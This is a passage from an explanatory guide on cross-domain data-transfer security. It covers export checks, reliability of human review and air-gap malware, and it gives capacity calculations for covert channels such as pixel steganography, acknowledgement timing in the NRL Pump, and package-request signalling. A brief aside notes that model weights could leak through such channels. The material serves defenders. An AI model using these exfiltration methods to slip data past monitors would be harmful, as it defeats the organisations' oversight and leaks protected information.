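Chelsea Manning was a US Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad, with authorised access to SIPRNet, the American military's network for secret information. In early 2010 she copied files onto rewritable discs, took them out of her workplace and sent the data to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. The files included about 390,000 reports on the war in Iraq, 90,000 on the war in Afghanistan and 250,000 diplomatic cables. In online chats before her arrest that May, she described bringing in a disc labelled as Lady Gaga's music, erasing the songs and writing data in their place.

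The military's ban on thumb drives after agent.btz was still in force when Chelsea Manning copied the first war reports in early January 2010, but her workstation could write to discs. The files never went through an export filter. Server logs recorded much of the downloading, but nobody acted on them while it was happening. Prosecutors later used the logs at her court-martial in 2013.

WikiLeaks and several newspapers at first tried to limit the harm by publishing only selected cables, with vulnerable people's names removed. They lost control of the full set after a book by two journalists printed the password to an encrypted copy, and in September 2011 all the cables came out unredacted.

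The US government responded mainly by restricting removable media and database access and by monitoring users more closely. In March 2011 Defense Department officials told a Senate committee that they had disabled writing to removable media on all but about 12% of SIPRNet computers. Those computers kept the function for operational reasons, under tighter controls. The State Department cut off SIPRNet access to its cable database. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which created a National Insider Threat Task Force and required agencies with classified networks to run programmes for detecting insider threats.

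Disabling disc drives works whatever the user's motives are, unlike a warning message. A warning about hidden rows would probably have stopped the MoD's email, but it would not have stopped Manning. However, some staff still need to move data, and the exceptions made for them are a weakness. Administrators can also often get round controls that stop other users. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator rights, took a large number of files from the National Security Agency.

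### Automated checks on exports

Automated checks can help with data that leave through an approved route. The first is a *marking check*, which compares a file's label with what the destination is allowed to hold. The Australian Signals Directorate requires one for manual exports at every classification level. It works best on fixed-format messages, where a CDS can reliably read the classification from the same field every time. In an ordinary document, the label may be missing, wrong or deliberately false.

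A *keyword check*, or "dirty word" search, looks for terms that suggest a file should stay where it is, such as classification labels and the code names of secret projects. Australia requires keyword checks on all text in manual exports from secret and top secret systems. These checks are good at catching a secret paragraph that somebody pasted in and that still contains its code name.

Word-list checks also miss a lot. A misspelt code name may not match the list, and the checker can't search a picture of a page unless it can recognise the letters. It must also unpack compressed files and decrypt encrypted ones, or block them. Even then, a sentence such as "the submarine leaves on Tuesday" can be secret without containing any word on the list. Adding more words produces more false alarms (a simple search for "secret" also stops files containing "secretary"), and staff who see too many may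 stop taking them seriously. The list is itself sensitive, since it may name projects whose existence is secret.

Restricting formats makes the other checks more reliable. GCSB's *Data Transfers* (2025), another section of New Zealand's security manual, distinguishes highly formatted text from all other data. Highly formatted text has no free-text fields, and each field accepts only predefined formats and values. A ship's position report can meet this standard, so nobody can paste a paragraph into it by mistake. When exporting other data from confidential, secret and top secret systems, agencies must also limit the types of data. GCSB acknowledges that ordinary text is hard to check automatically.

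*Volume thresholds* limit how much data can leave at once or over a period. New Zealand requires size limits on these exports and monitoring for overuse and unusual patterns. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants a CDS to act when the size, quantity or type of traffic passes a set threshold, and to alert staff or block the transfer when data arrive at an unexpected time.

The crude volume check would probably have worked better on the Afghan spreadsheet than the more sophisticated checks. The hidden rows held the same kind of personal data as the rows the official meant to send, so a search for suspicious words might have failed to distinguish them. But the file covered about 125 times as many applicants as intended, so a limit of a few hundred rows would have stopped it, if someone had set the limit to fit the task. Converting the spreadsheet to plain text with every row visible would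 also have given the official a chance to notice the extra rows.

A thief who knows the threshold can stay under it. Someone who removes 100 kB a day takes about 36 MB in a year, which is a lot of text. Thresholds are therefore more useful when the ministry also adds up transfers over months and compares each user with colleagues who do similar work.

For secret and top secret systems, Australia also requires a trustworthy source to digitally sign data that it has approved for export. For manual exports, staff must validate the signature before the data leave. This prevents anyone from swapping the file or adding to it after approval. But the signature covers everything in the file, including anything the approver didn't see, so a spreadsheet with hidden rows would still have a valid signature.

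### Hidden data and covert channels

Somebody who expects these checks can hide data inside a file that looks ordinary, a practice called *steganography*. Unlike encryption, which usually hides only what a message says, steganography tries to hide that the message exists. It creates a *covert channel*, a path that the system's designers did not intend to carry information. Covert channels can also work without files, for example through the timing of a system's replies.

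According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, data can be hidden among valid data in effectively unlimited ways. It concludes that a CDS that handles complex data types is unlikely to eliminate exfiltration and can only reduce the bandwidth of covert channels (how much data they can carry in a given time). It also warns that dirty word filtering alone will not stop deliberate exfiltration.

A photograph shows how large such a channel can be. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, and each pixel stores three colour values (red, green and blue) as numbers from 0 to 255. Changing a value by one makes no visible difference, so each value has room for one hidden bit:

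1,000,000 pixels × 3 values × 1 bit = 3,000,000 bits

3,000,000 bits ÷ 8 = 375,000 bytes = 375 kB

In plain text, 375 kB is around 60,000 English words, the length of a short novel. That is about 11 characters for each of the 33,345 lines in the Afghan spreadsheet, roughly enough for a name on every line. A reviewer comparing the original picture with the altered one on a screen would see no difference. If the ministry exported 20 such pictures a day, they could carry up to 7.5 MB in total.

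*Re-encoding* reduces this. The CDS opens the picture and writes it out as a new file, preferably in a lossy format such as JPEG, which saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. The hidden bits are part of that detail, so many of them change. Halving the picture's width and height also helps, because the remaining quarter of the pixels could hold at most about 94 kB in the same way. The CDS can damage a hidden message without detecting it, just as converting an import can remove an exploit that no scanner recognised.

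Information theory gives a rough idea of how much damage is enough. Assume that re-encoding flips each hidden bit at random with probability *p*, and that the thief knows *p* but not which bits will flip. The thief can then repeat some of the information so that the receiver can correct the errors, at the cost of space for the message. The most that one picture can reliably carry is

375 kB × (1 − H(*p*)), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

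H(*p*) measures the uncertainty that the random flips add to each bit. It is 0 when no bits flip and 1 when half of them do.

| Hidden bits that flip | Most that one picture can carry |
|---|---|
| None | 375 kB |
| 10% | about 199 kB |
| 25% | about 71 kB |
| 40% | about 11 kB |
| 50% | nothing |

Light re-encoding is therefore less effective than one might expect, since more than half of the capacity remains when a tenth of the bits flip. The reassuring result in the last row applies only to this one hiding place. The converter has to preserve whatever makes the picture useful, and anything it preserves could carry a message. A thief who knows how the converter works can hide data in features that survive it. These features usually have room for far less data, but they still have some, which is why the Australian guidance promises only a reduction.

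Whether a reduction is good enough depends on the size of the secret. Cutting a channel from 7.5 MB to 1 kB a day would make it impractical to steal a large database, or the weights of a large AI model, through exported pictures. It would do almost nothing to protect a 256-bit encryption key, which takes up 32 bytes. The ministry can better protect secrets that short by keeping them off any machine that prepares complex files for export, and by exporting simple formats where it can. Even a table of numbers can carry hidden data in digits the recipient doesn't need, but rounding removes those digits.

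## Human review and the authority to release

Boundary software checks for signs of a secret, such as a marking, a code name or an unusually large file. But an export depends on a harder decision about whether the recipient may have that content in that context.

Suppose the analysts' briefing says, "We expect the tanker to dock on Tuesday." The port publishes its docking schedule, but the sentence also reveals that the ministry is following the tanker, which may be secret this week. If the ministry announces next week that it will inspect the ship, the sentence will no longer reveal a secret. Even this week, the ministry might want to tell the coastguard but not the ship's owner.

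Most of the facts needed to decide whether to release the file are not in it. Software that handles language well could flag the sentence, but it would also need information about what the ministry has announced, what the recipient already knows and why the recipient wants the information. Somebody also has to be accountable for the decision if it turns out badly.

The recipient matters even when both networks have the same classification. Australian agencies mark some data for Australian eyes only and other data as releasable to particular partners. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that releasable data may be suitable for some foreign systems but not others. For secret and top secret systems, it requires procedures that keep such data, in text or any other form, off unsuitable foreign systems (ISM-1535). The US Department of Defense likewise requires staff to mark and disseminate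 transferred information correctly.

Many organisations use *reliable human review* to decide whether to transfer data. A knowledgeable, authorised person inspects the data and must approve or reject the transfer, and the system enforces and records the decision. Without enforcement, a colleague with a deadline can ignore the reviewer's decision.

### Requester, reviewer and release authority

Three roles are involved in a release:

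- **Requester:** the person who wants to send the data and can explain to whom and why.
- **Reviewer:** the person who reads the data and compares them with the rules on what is secret.
- **Release authority:** the person or system empowered to decide that the data may leave.

The requester usually knows the material best but has a reason to want the release approved. Requesters who wrote the file are also poor at checking it, because they tend to see what they meant to include. The British official who emailed the Afghan spreadsheet chose the file, judged it safe and sent it, so nobody else had a chance to notice its size. Chelsea Manning also needed nobody else's approval to copy files onto a disc.

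Review and release are separate because a file can pass one and fail the other. A reviewer may find nothing secret in the tanker briefing, and the release authority may still refuse to send it to a company that has no need for it. The reviewer may also find a secret that the authority decides to share with an ally. In a small office, one person may have to do both jobs. That is less dangerous than letting requesters review their own files, because that person has no stake in the request.

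### An assured file transfer, step by step

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees the classified computer systems of American defence contractors. Its term for moving data from a more classified system to a less classified one is *assured file transfer*. The steps below come from version 2.1 of the *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual*, dated 9 March 2020.

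DCSA has since replaced that version. Neto's *Best Practices for Obtaining & Maintaining an Authorized Information System*, a briefing for contractors' security managers, treats version 2.2 as the primary guide. DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)* page says contractors now follow the DCSA Assessment and Authorization Guide, available from a government system or by email request. The guide was newly published in March 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Current practice may therefore differ in detail from the 2020 procedure.

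Suppose a company builds radar for the navy, and an engineer needs to send an unclassified presentation from the company's secret system to a parts supplier. Only a *data transfer agent*, a trained person the company has appointed in writing, may move it. DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* has spaces for three signatures. The agent's manager requests the appointment and promises to order transfers to unclassified systems only when absolutely necessary. The agent accepts responsibility for following the procedure. A security officer then certifies that the agent has been briefed on the risks and knows the relevant *classification guides*, which specify which facts about a programme are secret. DCSA tells companies to keep the number of agents to a minimum.

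DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, an older Q&A page, explains that only the security manager or a designated representative may enable writing to removable media, and only the agent may make the transfer. DCSA calls this split *dual authorisation*. An export also needs *two-person integrity*, meaning two authorised people must be physically present from start to finish. DCSA does not require this for imports, although the owner of the information may require it. For an import, a single agent can scan the files twice for malware, preferably with products from different vendors.

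A *subject matter expert*, who knows the radar programme and what is classified about it, is responsible for making sure that the file gets a proper review. The transfer then goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent takes a factory-fresh disc, scans it for viruses and creates an empty folder for the transfer, so that stray files stay behind.
2. The reviewers open the presentation in the program that made it. They read the headers, footers, speaker notes and master slides. On each slide they ungroup the drawings and step through every object. If they can't see an object, they move it or change its colour until they can, or they delete it. They also open the data behind each embedded chart.
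3. They save the slides in one of five permitted formats: plain text, HTML, JPEG, BMP or GIF.
4. They look at every converted file. DCSA explicitly rules out checking only random samples.
5. They check that the file names are not classified and that the files do not reveal something more sensitive in combination.
6. The agent copies the files to the disc, write-protects it, lists its contents and compares each copy with its original.
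7. The agent labels the disc with its classification and records the transfer. The log gives the date, the person who asked, the file's name, format and classification, the source and destination systems, the number of copies and the reason for the export. It also names both people who took part.

Reviewers normally convert a file before they read it, but they read presentations and drawings before converting them. Converting a slide to a picture merges its layers, so nobody can delete a single classified label afterward.

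Reviewers who open a text file in Microsoft Word must turn on hidden text and tracked changes, and read the comments, footnotes and file properties. Spreadsheets and databases must be converted to plain text. Programs may not cross, but someone can review the source code and send that for the recipient to compile on the low side. For Unix systems, DCSA also requires reviewers to treat any data they cannot understand as classified.

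Nobody in this procedure has the title of release authority. DCSA approves the formats and the procedure in advance, and the company's own people apply them to each file. This makes transfers quicker, but it also leaves most of the release decision to the reviewers. They must at least record a reason for the export, in this case why the supplier needs the presentation.

The procedure is good at finding ordinary hidden content, such as notes and covered text, but a reviewer can't see data hidden in the pixels of a picture. BMP, one of the permitted formats, normally preserves every pixel exactly, so it would keep that data intact.

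Checklists also go out of date. The 2020 manual refers to Netscape and Microsoft Photo Editor, which were already obsolete. A list of menus to open can only cover the hiding places known when it was written, and each new version of an office program may add more. This may be one reason DCSA recommends an automated review tool over a manual checklist.

### The Australian export controls

The September 2026 Australian manual is much less specific about how to inspect a file's contents, but stricter about who approves an export and about protecting the file after approval.

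| Stage | Australian control | Systems covered | DCSA, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A trustworthy source reviews and authorises the data (ISM-0664) | Secret, top secret | Reviewers check every file under a procedure that DCSA has approved |
| Who may approve | Only people and systems that the chief information security officer has verified and authorised (ISM-0665) | Secret, top secret | The company appoints agents and briefs them |
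| Protecting the approved file | The trustworthy source signs the data digitally (ISM-0675), and staff validate the signature on manual exports (ISM-0669) | Secret, top secret | Two people attend throughout, and the agent compares the copies with the originals |
| Markings | Staff check manual exports for unsuitable markings (ISM-1187) | All | Reviewers establish the classification, and the agent labels the disc |
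| Keywords | Staff search all text in manual exports (ISM-0669) | Secret, top secret | DCSA recommends an automated review tool |
| Failed checks | Staff quarantine the data until someone reviews them and decides (ISM-1779) | All | On Unix systems, a disc with unintended data on it counts as classified |
| Log checks | Staff verify part of the log at least monthly (ISM-1294) | All | The agent keeps the record with the audit records |
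| Full log checks | Staff verify the whole log at least monthly (ISM-0660) | Secret, top secret | The agent keeps the record with the audit records |

The digital signature lets approval and transfer happen at different times and in different places. A security officer can approve the briefing in the morning, and a colleague can export it in the afternoon after checking that nobody has altered it. An organisation could combine this with the American procedure, which gets similar protection by keeping two people in the room. That takes more staff time but may also deter an agent from copying an extra file.

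A "trustworthy source" can be a person or a system. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the chief information security officer or a delegate as an example, but ISM-0665, updated in September 2026, covers "people and systems". An automated release authority makes sense for position reports with fixed fields, where the organisation can decide in advance which values may go to which recipient, but much less sense for the tanker briefing. The control leaves this choice to the chief information security officer, so how much human judgement goes into an Australian export depends on what that officer has authorised. Either way, the people who make transfers remain accountable for them (ISM-0661).

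Review before export is mandatory only for secret and top secret systems. On a less classified system, the specific controls on a manual export are the marking check, quarantine after a failed check, and logging. But the harm from a leak doesn't always match the system's classification. A system below secret might hold a list of people an armed group wants to kill, and these controls would not require anyone to review the list before a colleague exported it.

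The logs help reviewers find abuse that the earlier checks missed. The Australian Signals Directorate wants each entry to record who authorised the transfer, what moved, where from or to, when, why and how. Someone reading a month of entries could notice that one analyst has exported far more than the others or has given the same vague reason 40 times. By then the files have left, so reviewing the logs is better at stopping a series of thefts than a single one.

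### How much reviewers miss

The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that people often miss hidden content, a warning that applies as much to exports as to imports. DCSA reports that careless methods, shortcuts and untrained users have compromised sensitive and classified information, although it gives no figures.

A related problem is that people often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers looked at cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects on a noisy background and said whether each picture contained a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they also took less time to decide that a picture contained none, which suggests that they gave up searching sooner.

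In 2007 Wolfe and others found the same effect with realistic X-ray images of airport baggage, where observers missed 46% of the rare targets. But other researchers found that people could catch their mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last response. At least some of the misses in their experiment seemed to come from answering too fast rather than failing to see the target.

The effect may be stronger when each kind of target is rare by itself. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Secrets also come in many kinds, and a reviewer who sees project names every week might see an informant's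 name once in ten years.

These miss rates do not apply directly to export review. The participants searched pictures, while a reviewer mostly reads text, can take several minutes over each file, knows the subject, and can ask the author what a sentence means. But a secret may be harder to recognize than the tools the participants looked for, because it can look like an ordinary remark about a ship. A reviewer who approves a file too fast may also be unable to correct the mistake, because the file has already left. The most plausible lesson is that a reviewer who has approved hundreds of clean files in a row will be less alert when reading the next one.

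The US Department of Energy's audits of declassified government records are a closer match, because agencies had approved those records for public release under real classification rules. In 1998 Congress ordered a plan to prevent agencies from accidentally releasing nuclear weapons information with their old files. The department audited files that other agencies had already declassified and found pages that still contained such information, which shows that this kind of failure happens outside the laboratory.

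The ministry can't estimate its own miss rate from the audits either. The agencies were processing huge collections of old paper, sometimes without reading every page, and their staff may not have recognised a detail of a weapon's design. An analyst who reviews one briefing on a familiar subject should do better. The case does support the requirement that a reviewer be knowledgeable, since even a slow, careful reader can miss a secret in an unfamiliar field. Congress's main remedy was page-by-page review, except for files that were highly unlikely to contain nuclear weapons information.

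### Sampling and second reviewers

Reading everything is slow, so a busy organisation may be tempted to check a sample. Suppose the ministry wants to export 10,000 files, of which five are sensitive, and its reviewers read a random 5%, or 500 files. Each sensitive file has a 95% chance of being outside the sample. The chance that all five are outside it is

(9,500/10,000) × (9,499/9,999) × (9,498/9,998) × (9,497/9,997) × (9,496/9,996) ≈ 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

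There is a 77% chance that the sample contains none of the sensitive files. If the reviewers also miss 30% of the sensitive files they read, the chance of finding none rises to about 84%.

Even perfect reviewers would have to read about 45% of the files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. If they found one, they would probably stop the export and read the rest. If they instead removed only the files they found and sent the others, they would have to read about 99% to have a 95% chance of removing all five.

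A clean sample is also weak evidence that the collection is safe. Even if 58 of the 10,000 files were sensitive, a random sample of 500 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. This supports DCSA's ban on random samples. Checking only part of a log each month, which ISM-1294 allows, has the same weakness if few entries are suspicious. Sampling is more useful after a full review, when a second team can reread some of the approved files to look for a common type of mistake.

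One person who reviews every file can still miss many sensitive ones. At a 30% miss rate, 1.5 of the five sensitive files will get out on average, and the chance of stopping all five is only about 17%.

Adding a second reviewer, and releasing a file only if both approve it, seems to solve much of this problem. If each misses 30%, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of sensitive files. But this holds only if their errors are independent, meaning that a file that fools one reviewer is no more likely than any other sensitive file to fool the other. In general, if each reviewer misses a share *m* and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

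*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

For *m* = 0.3, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Sensitive files that both miss | Average number released out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | about 14% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | about 20% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.5 |

In practice the two reviewers' errors are likely to be correlated, because some secrets are harder to recognise than others and people with the same training and checklist will tend to overlook the same ones. If the secret is in a hidden row that neither reviewer opens, both will miss it, and the second review adds almost nothing. A reviewer may also check less carefully after learning that a colleague has already approved the file.

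Two-person integrity does not provide two independent reviews if both people review the file together at one screen. They see the same display at the same speed and can talk each other out of a doubt. This arrangement is better suited to preventing one person from secretly copying an extra file. An organisation that also wants two chances to recognise a secret needs two separate readings, with each reviewer recording a decision before seeing the other's.

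### Making review more reliable

These figures describe how often people miss something. They don't justify replacing human review with software, which is no better at deciding whether the coastguard may know about the tanker. It makes more sense to give software the work that people do badly, chiefly finding hidden content and searching long files, and to change the reviewer's task so that the rest is manageable.

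Simpler formats help most because they can show the reviewer everything in the file. A plain text file has no hidden rows, layers or comments, so a reviewer who reads to the end has at least seen all the text. This also makes a second reviewer more valuable, because the two can no longer both miss a secret by failing to open the same hidden layer. However, recipients lose formulas, formatting and editable drawings, which some of them need.

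Where people need a richer format, a tool can list every comment, tracked change, hidden row and embedded object in a document, which is much more dependable than opening menus one by one. Two reviewers could also use tools from different vendors, as DCSA suggests for the two virus scans on imports, so that a gap in one tool does not affect both reviews.

Smaller volumes give reviewers time to read. At five minutes a file, one person would need about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks of 40 hours, to read the 10,000 files. A second independent reading would double that time. Few organisations would pay for this, so in practice they must often choose between exporting fewer files and reviewing all of them badly. The release authority can help by asking whether the recipient needs all 10,000, and DCSA's instruction to transfer only when absolutely necessary has the same effect.

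Rotating the pairs of reviewers should make their errors less similar, especially if one knows the subject and the other knows the classification rules. It also stops two people from habitually trusting each other's approvals, and makes it harder for a corrupt requester to rely on a friendly pair. Rotation must be limited enough that reviewers still know the material, as the nuclear files suggest.

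The ministry can also plant test files that contain invented secrets, much as airports add images of fake weapons to the X-rays their screeners see. This would measure the ministry's own miss rate, so it would not have to rely on one from an experiment with pictures of tools. The test files would do less to keep reviewers alert, because the ministry would have to add about 96 of them to the 10,000 just to bring sensitive files up to 1% of the total, the level at which Wolfe's observers missed 30%.

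Some exports remain unreadable in any format. The Information Security Oversight Office recorded that in March 2026 contractors' representatives asked for more guidance on software licences and encryption equipment updates that need data to leave a classified system when they cannot be validated over the internet. A licence request may be a string of random-looking characters, and a reviewer can check only its length, origin and destination. Under DCSA's rule for unintelligible data on Unix systems, the reviewer would have to treat it as classified. Before making an exception, the release authority should consider that a string of 64 hexadecimal characters can hold a 256-bit encryption key.

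## How the two directions affect each other

Most export controls target people who already work on the secret network and might be careless or disloyal. An outsider can reach the same position by sending in malware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists this as a separate first-order threat, in which someone with access only to the low side passes malicious software up so that secrets can leak down by the return path.

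Suppose the ministry's import checks miss an exploit in a shipping spreadsheet, and the exploit installs a program that hides intelligence assessments in the photographs analysts export every week. The import failure then leaks secrets, and cleaning the machines does not undo the leak.

Assessors who rate the two paths separately tend to miss the risk from an outsider who uses both. They will ask how often staff make mistakes and how many of them might be spies when assessing the export path, and how much damage malware could do to files and machines when assessing the import path.

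Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that in any year the ministry has a 2% chance of losing secrets if its network is free of malware. Malware has a 5% chance of getting in, and in a year when it does, the chance of losing secrets rises to 60%. The overall chance is then

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.049

That is 4.9%, more than twice the 2% that an assessment of the staff alone would give. Halving the chance that malware gets in would reduce the total to about 3.5%, while halving the ordinary leaks would reduce it to about 4%. With these numbers, better import checks would protect the ministry's secrets more than better training for the people who export files.

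The ministry also has two chances to stop the combined attack, because the thief needs both a way in and a way out. It has only one chance to stop a saboteur, who needs only a way in, or a disloyal analyst, who needs only a way out.

### Malware that crosses air gaps

Attackers have used this combination for years. ESET (2021) compared the 17 publicly known malware frameworks (sets of programs that work together) built for air-gapped networks. All were designed for some form of espionage and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. University researchers have demonstrated many other, more exotic ways to get data out of an isolated computer, but ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using one. It therefore advises organisations to deal with USB drives first.

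About half of the frameworks could only carry data out, so their makers had to decide in advance which files to steal and could not update the malware once it was inside. The others could also carry commands in, although most accepted only a few, such as an order to collect certain files or run a program from the drive. Usually an infected computer on the internet linked the drive to the attackers, so they did not need to be on site. More rarely, someone on site seems to have prepared the drive and collected the results.

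ESET's definition partly explains why every framework was for spying. It covers only malware with a hidden offline channel that can at least carry data out, so a worm built only to break machines would not count. Even Stuxnet collected information about the engineering projects on the computers it infected, according to ESET, quoted by SecurityWeek.

The study also covers only malware that somebody found. Security companies discover much of it through reports that their products send back, and machines on an isolated network send none. One of the tools, USBStealer, dates back to at least 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. Although the 17 cases show that attackers want to combine the two directions, they can't be used to estimate how often the attempt succeeds.

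ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes an espionage group that used the same drive to move data into and out of isolated systems. The group targeted such systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019. Between May 2022 and March 2024, it used a different set of tools against a government organisation in an EU country.

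According to ESET, the embassy attack started on a computer connected to the internet. Malware there copied itself to any USB drive plugged into the computer, and a user probably ran it on an isolated machine by mistake. The drive brought back a description of that machine. The attackers responded with programs for the machine, which the drive carried in on its next trip and which ran automatically. Another program on the connected computer took stolen files from the drive and sent them to the attackers. ESET never found the components that infected the drive and copied the stolen files onto it, so it inferred those steps. It also doesn't know how the attackers got into the first computer.

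The embassy malware exchanged data only through drives that had been plugged into both kinds of machine. An organisation could block that version by using each disc in one direction only, so that import discs never leave the secret network and every export starts with a blank disc. But attackers could adapt by sending commands in on one disc and getting files back on another. Separate discs mainly make the checks easier, because anything on an export disc that the analyst did not put there is suspicious, whereas a drive that goes back and forth accumulates files that nobody can account for.

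### What an import reveals

An import can disclose information even without malware, as happens when the ministry requests data on particular ships. If programmers on the secret network request a particular version of a software package, the operator of the download server learns something about what they are building. A request for an old version may also reveal which known flaws their systems have.

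Malware can turn package requests into a covert channel. If it can choose freely among 1,024 packages, each request can carry 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). It could then send a 256-bit encryption key in 26 requests, all for real packages.

The ministry can close much of this channel by copying the whole catalogue at fixed times, whatever its programmers need. The server then receives the same request every time. But the ministry imports far more software than it uses, and has to check all of it or leave some of it in the staging area. A measure that protects secrecy can therefore make the malware problem worse.

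### The Naval Research Laboratory Pump

Even a bare acknowledgement can leak data. Computers normally acknowledge each message so that the sender knows whether to send it again. Without acknowledgements, a machine on the office network might delete a file that never reached the secret network. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) of the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed a device that would keep the acknowledgements but limit what they could reveal.

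An ordinary gateway may store incoming messages in a buffer before passing them up to the secret network, and acknowledge each message as soon as it has stored it. While the buffer has room, the timing of the acknowledgements reveals nothing about the secret side. Once the buffer is full, the gateway must wait for the secret side to accept a message before it can store and acknowledge another.

Malware on the secret side can exploit that wait. It lets the buffer fill, then accepts the next message after a short delay to signal a 0 or a long delay to signal a 1. An accomplice on the office side measures the delays and reads the bits.

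Kang and Moskowitz calculated how fast this channel could be. Let the short delay be θ and the long one 2θ, and let N(*k*) be the number of different signals that fit into a time *k*. Every signal ends with either a short delay or a long one, so

N(*k*) = N(*k* − θ) + N(*k* − 2θ)

The Fibonacci numbers follow the same rule, so N grows by a factor of (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, in each period θ. The capacity is therefore log₂(1.618)/θ, or about 0.69/θ bits per unit of time. Using more than two delay lengths can raise the capacity towards 1/θ. If θ is 10 milliseconds, the malware can send about 69 bits a second with two delay lengths, and never more than 100 however many it uses.

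In *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues built an ordinary gateway of this kind at the University of Arizona and put the capacity of its covert channel at about 33 bits a second. In practice, Internet software often confirms several packets at once, so only about one acknowledgement in four carried a usable delay.

The Pump keeps the buffer but changes the timing of acknowledgements. It records how long the secret side took to accept each of the last *m* messages and averages those times. It then delays each acknowledgement to the office side by a random amount, so that the office side waits about that long on average. The office side therefore sends messages roughly as fast as the secret side can accept them, and the buffer seldom fills. One slow response barely changes an average over many messages, and the random delay obscures much of that small change.

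The random delay must not have a fixed maximum. If it never exceeded one second, a longer wait could only come from the secret side and would be an unambiguous signal. Kang and Moskowitz chose an exponential distribution, in which longer delays become rarer but have no upper limit. A real device would eventually have to time out, but the timeout could be very long.

When there is no malware, the Pump should barely slow transfers, because sending faster would only fill the buffer. But it makes clear signals much harder for malware to send. In one strategy that Kang and Moskowitz analysed, the malware accepts *m* messages quickly to bring the average down, then waits for the buffer to fill before signalling. Each signal takes at least (2*m* + 1)θ.

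After considering two other strategies, they estimate that the worst-case capacity is less than 1/*n* of the ordinary gateway's, where *n* is the number of messages the buffer holds and *m* is at least as large. With a buffer of 100 messages, the limit of 100 bits a second would fall below 1 bit a second. Malware that could have sent a 256-bit key in about three seconds would need more than four minutes, which is still not much protection.

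Ogurtsov and colleagues objected that the estimate covers only the strategies its makers had considered, and that other strategies might work better. The Pump passes the average from its trusted secret side to the office side with every message, and the average can contain many bits.

Their alternative, the Quantized Pump, lets the secret side pass down exactly one bit every *T* seconds, which tells the office side to speed up or slow down by a fixed step. This limits the channel to 1/*T* bits a second, provided the two halves don't affect each other in some other way, such as by sharing a processor. Slower feedback requires a larger buffer. In one of their examples, with a bit every 10 seconds and a maximum speed of 100 kB a second, the buffer might need 5.5 MB, which was acceptable for many uses even then. Leaking the key at one bit every 10 seconds would take about 43 minutes.

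The laboratory built the Pump, as Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck recount in *The Pump*. Kadloor, Kiyavash and colleagues (2012), including Kang and Moskowitz, later derived an upper bound on the Pump's covert channel in certain situations.

### Which way should a diode point?

A data diode blocks all acknowledgements. If it points up, from the office network to the secret one, malware that gets in cannot use the same path to send anything back. But a message is lost if it is damaged on the way or arrives when the buffer is full, and the sender cannot detect the loss. Numbering the messages lets the receiver detect gaps, and sending everything twice makes gaps rarer.

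An upward diode works well for data that are hard to inspect but only need to travel one way. The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written in 2026 with agencies from six other countries, gives the example of an isolated security monitoring system that takes in logs and recorded network traffic. These may contain attacks that no filter recognises. If an attack succeeds, it can damage the monitoring system but can't send anything back through the diode.

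If the diode points down, the secret network can send data out, and neither malware nor commands can come in through it. The diode does nothing to stop spillage or theft, because a stolen document can pass through it just as an approved briefing can.

An organisation that needs both directions can combine two diodes on separate paths, each with its own filters.

| Arrangement | What it blocks | What remains | Cost to reliability |
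|---|---|---|---|
| Diode pointing up | All data leaving by that path, including acknowledgements | Malware coming in, and sabotage planned in advance | The office side can't tell whether a file arrived |
| Diode pointing down | Malware, commands and requests coming in by that path | Spillage and theft | The secret side can't tell whether a file arrived |
| Separate paths with different filters | Whatever each filter recognises | Malware that passes one filter and gets data past the other | Acknowledgements can use the opposite path, but their timing may then carry data |

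Two diodes pointing in opposite directions allow traffic both ways, so the system as a whole loses the one-way guarantee of each diode. The NCSC warns against one common version, in which software on the trusted side processes untrusted content from one diode and also manages the flow out through the other. An attacker who used a hostile file to take over this software would also control the outbound flow. For a proper cross-domain design, the NCSC expects hardware to check at least the structure of untrusted content before any software on the trusted side parses it.

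Using different filters for the two paths helps because an attacker who can get past one may not be able to get past the other. The benefit is smaller if both filters rely on the same software library, since a single flaw could then let an attacker through both.

Other designs compromise between a diode and a normal acknowledgement. Ogurtsov and colleagues describe a trusted device, proposed by David Goldschlag, that confirms each message to the low side after a fixed time. If the high side has not accepted the message by then, the device shuts down the link until somebody resets it. The confirmations carry almost no timing information, but one slow machine can stop all traffic.

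### When integrity matters more than secrecy

A single downward diode would be a poor choice for the ministry, because it would keep out public shipping data and let secrets leave. It is often the best choice for a power station, because the readings can leave and nobody can use the diode to send commands to the turbines. Biba's strict integrity policy permits this flow, from high integrity to low.

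The NCSC's guidance for industrial systems recommends outbound-only traffic where possible, with hardware controls such as diodes for sites that face serious threats. In its example, a plant keeps its measurements in a database called a historian and copies them one way to a second historian in a buffer zone. Office staff and their programs query the copy, so they never connect to the plant's own systems.

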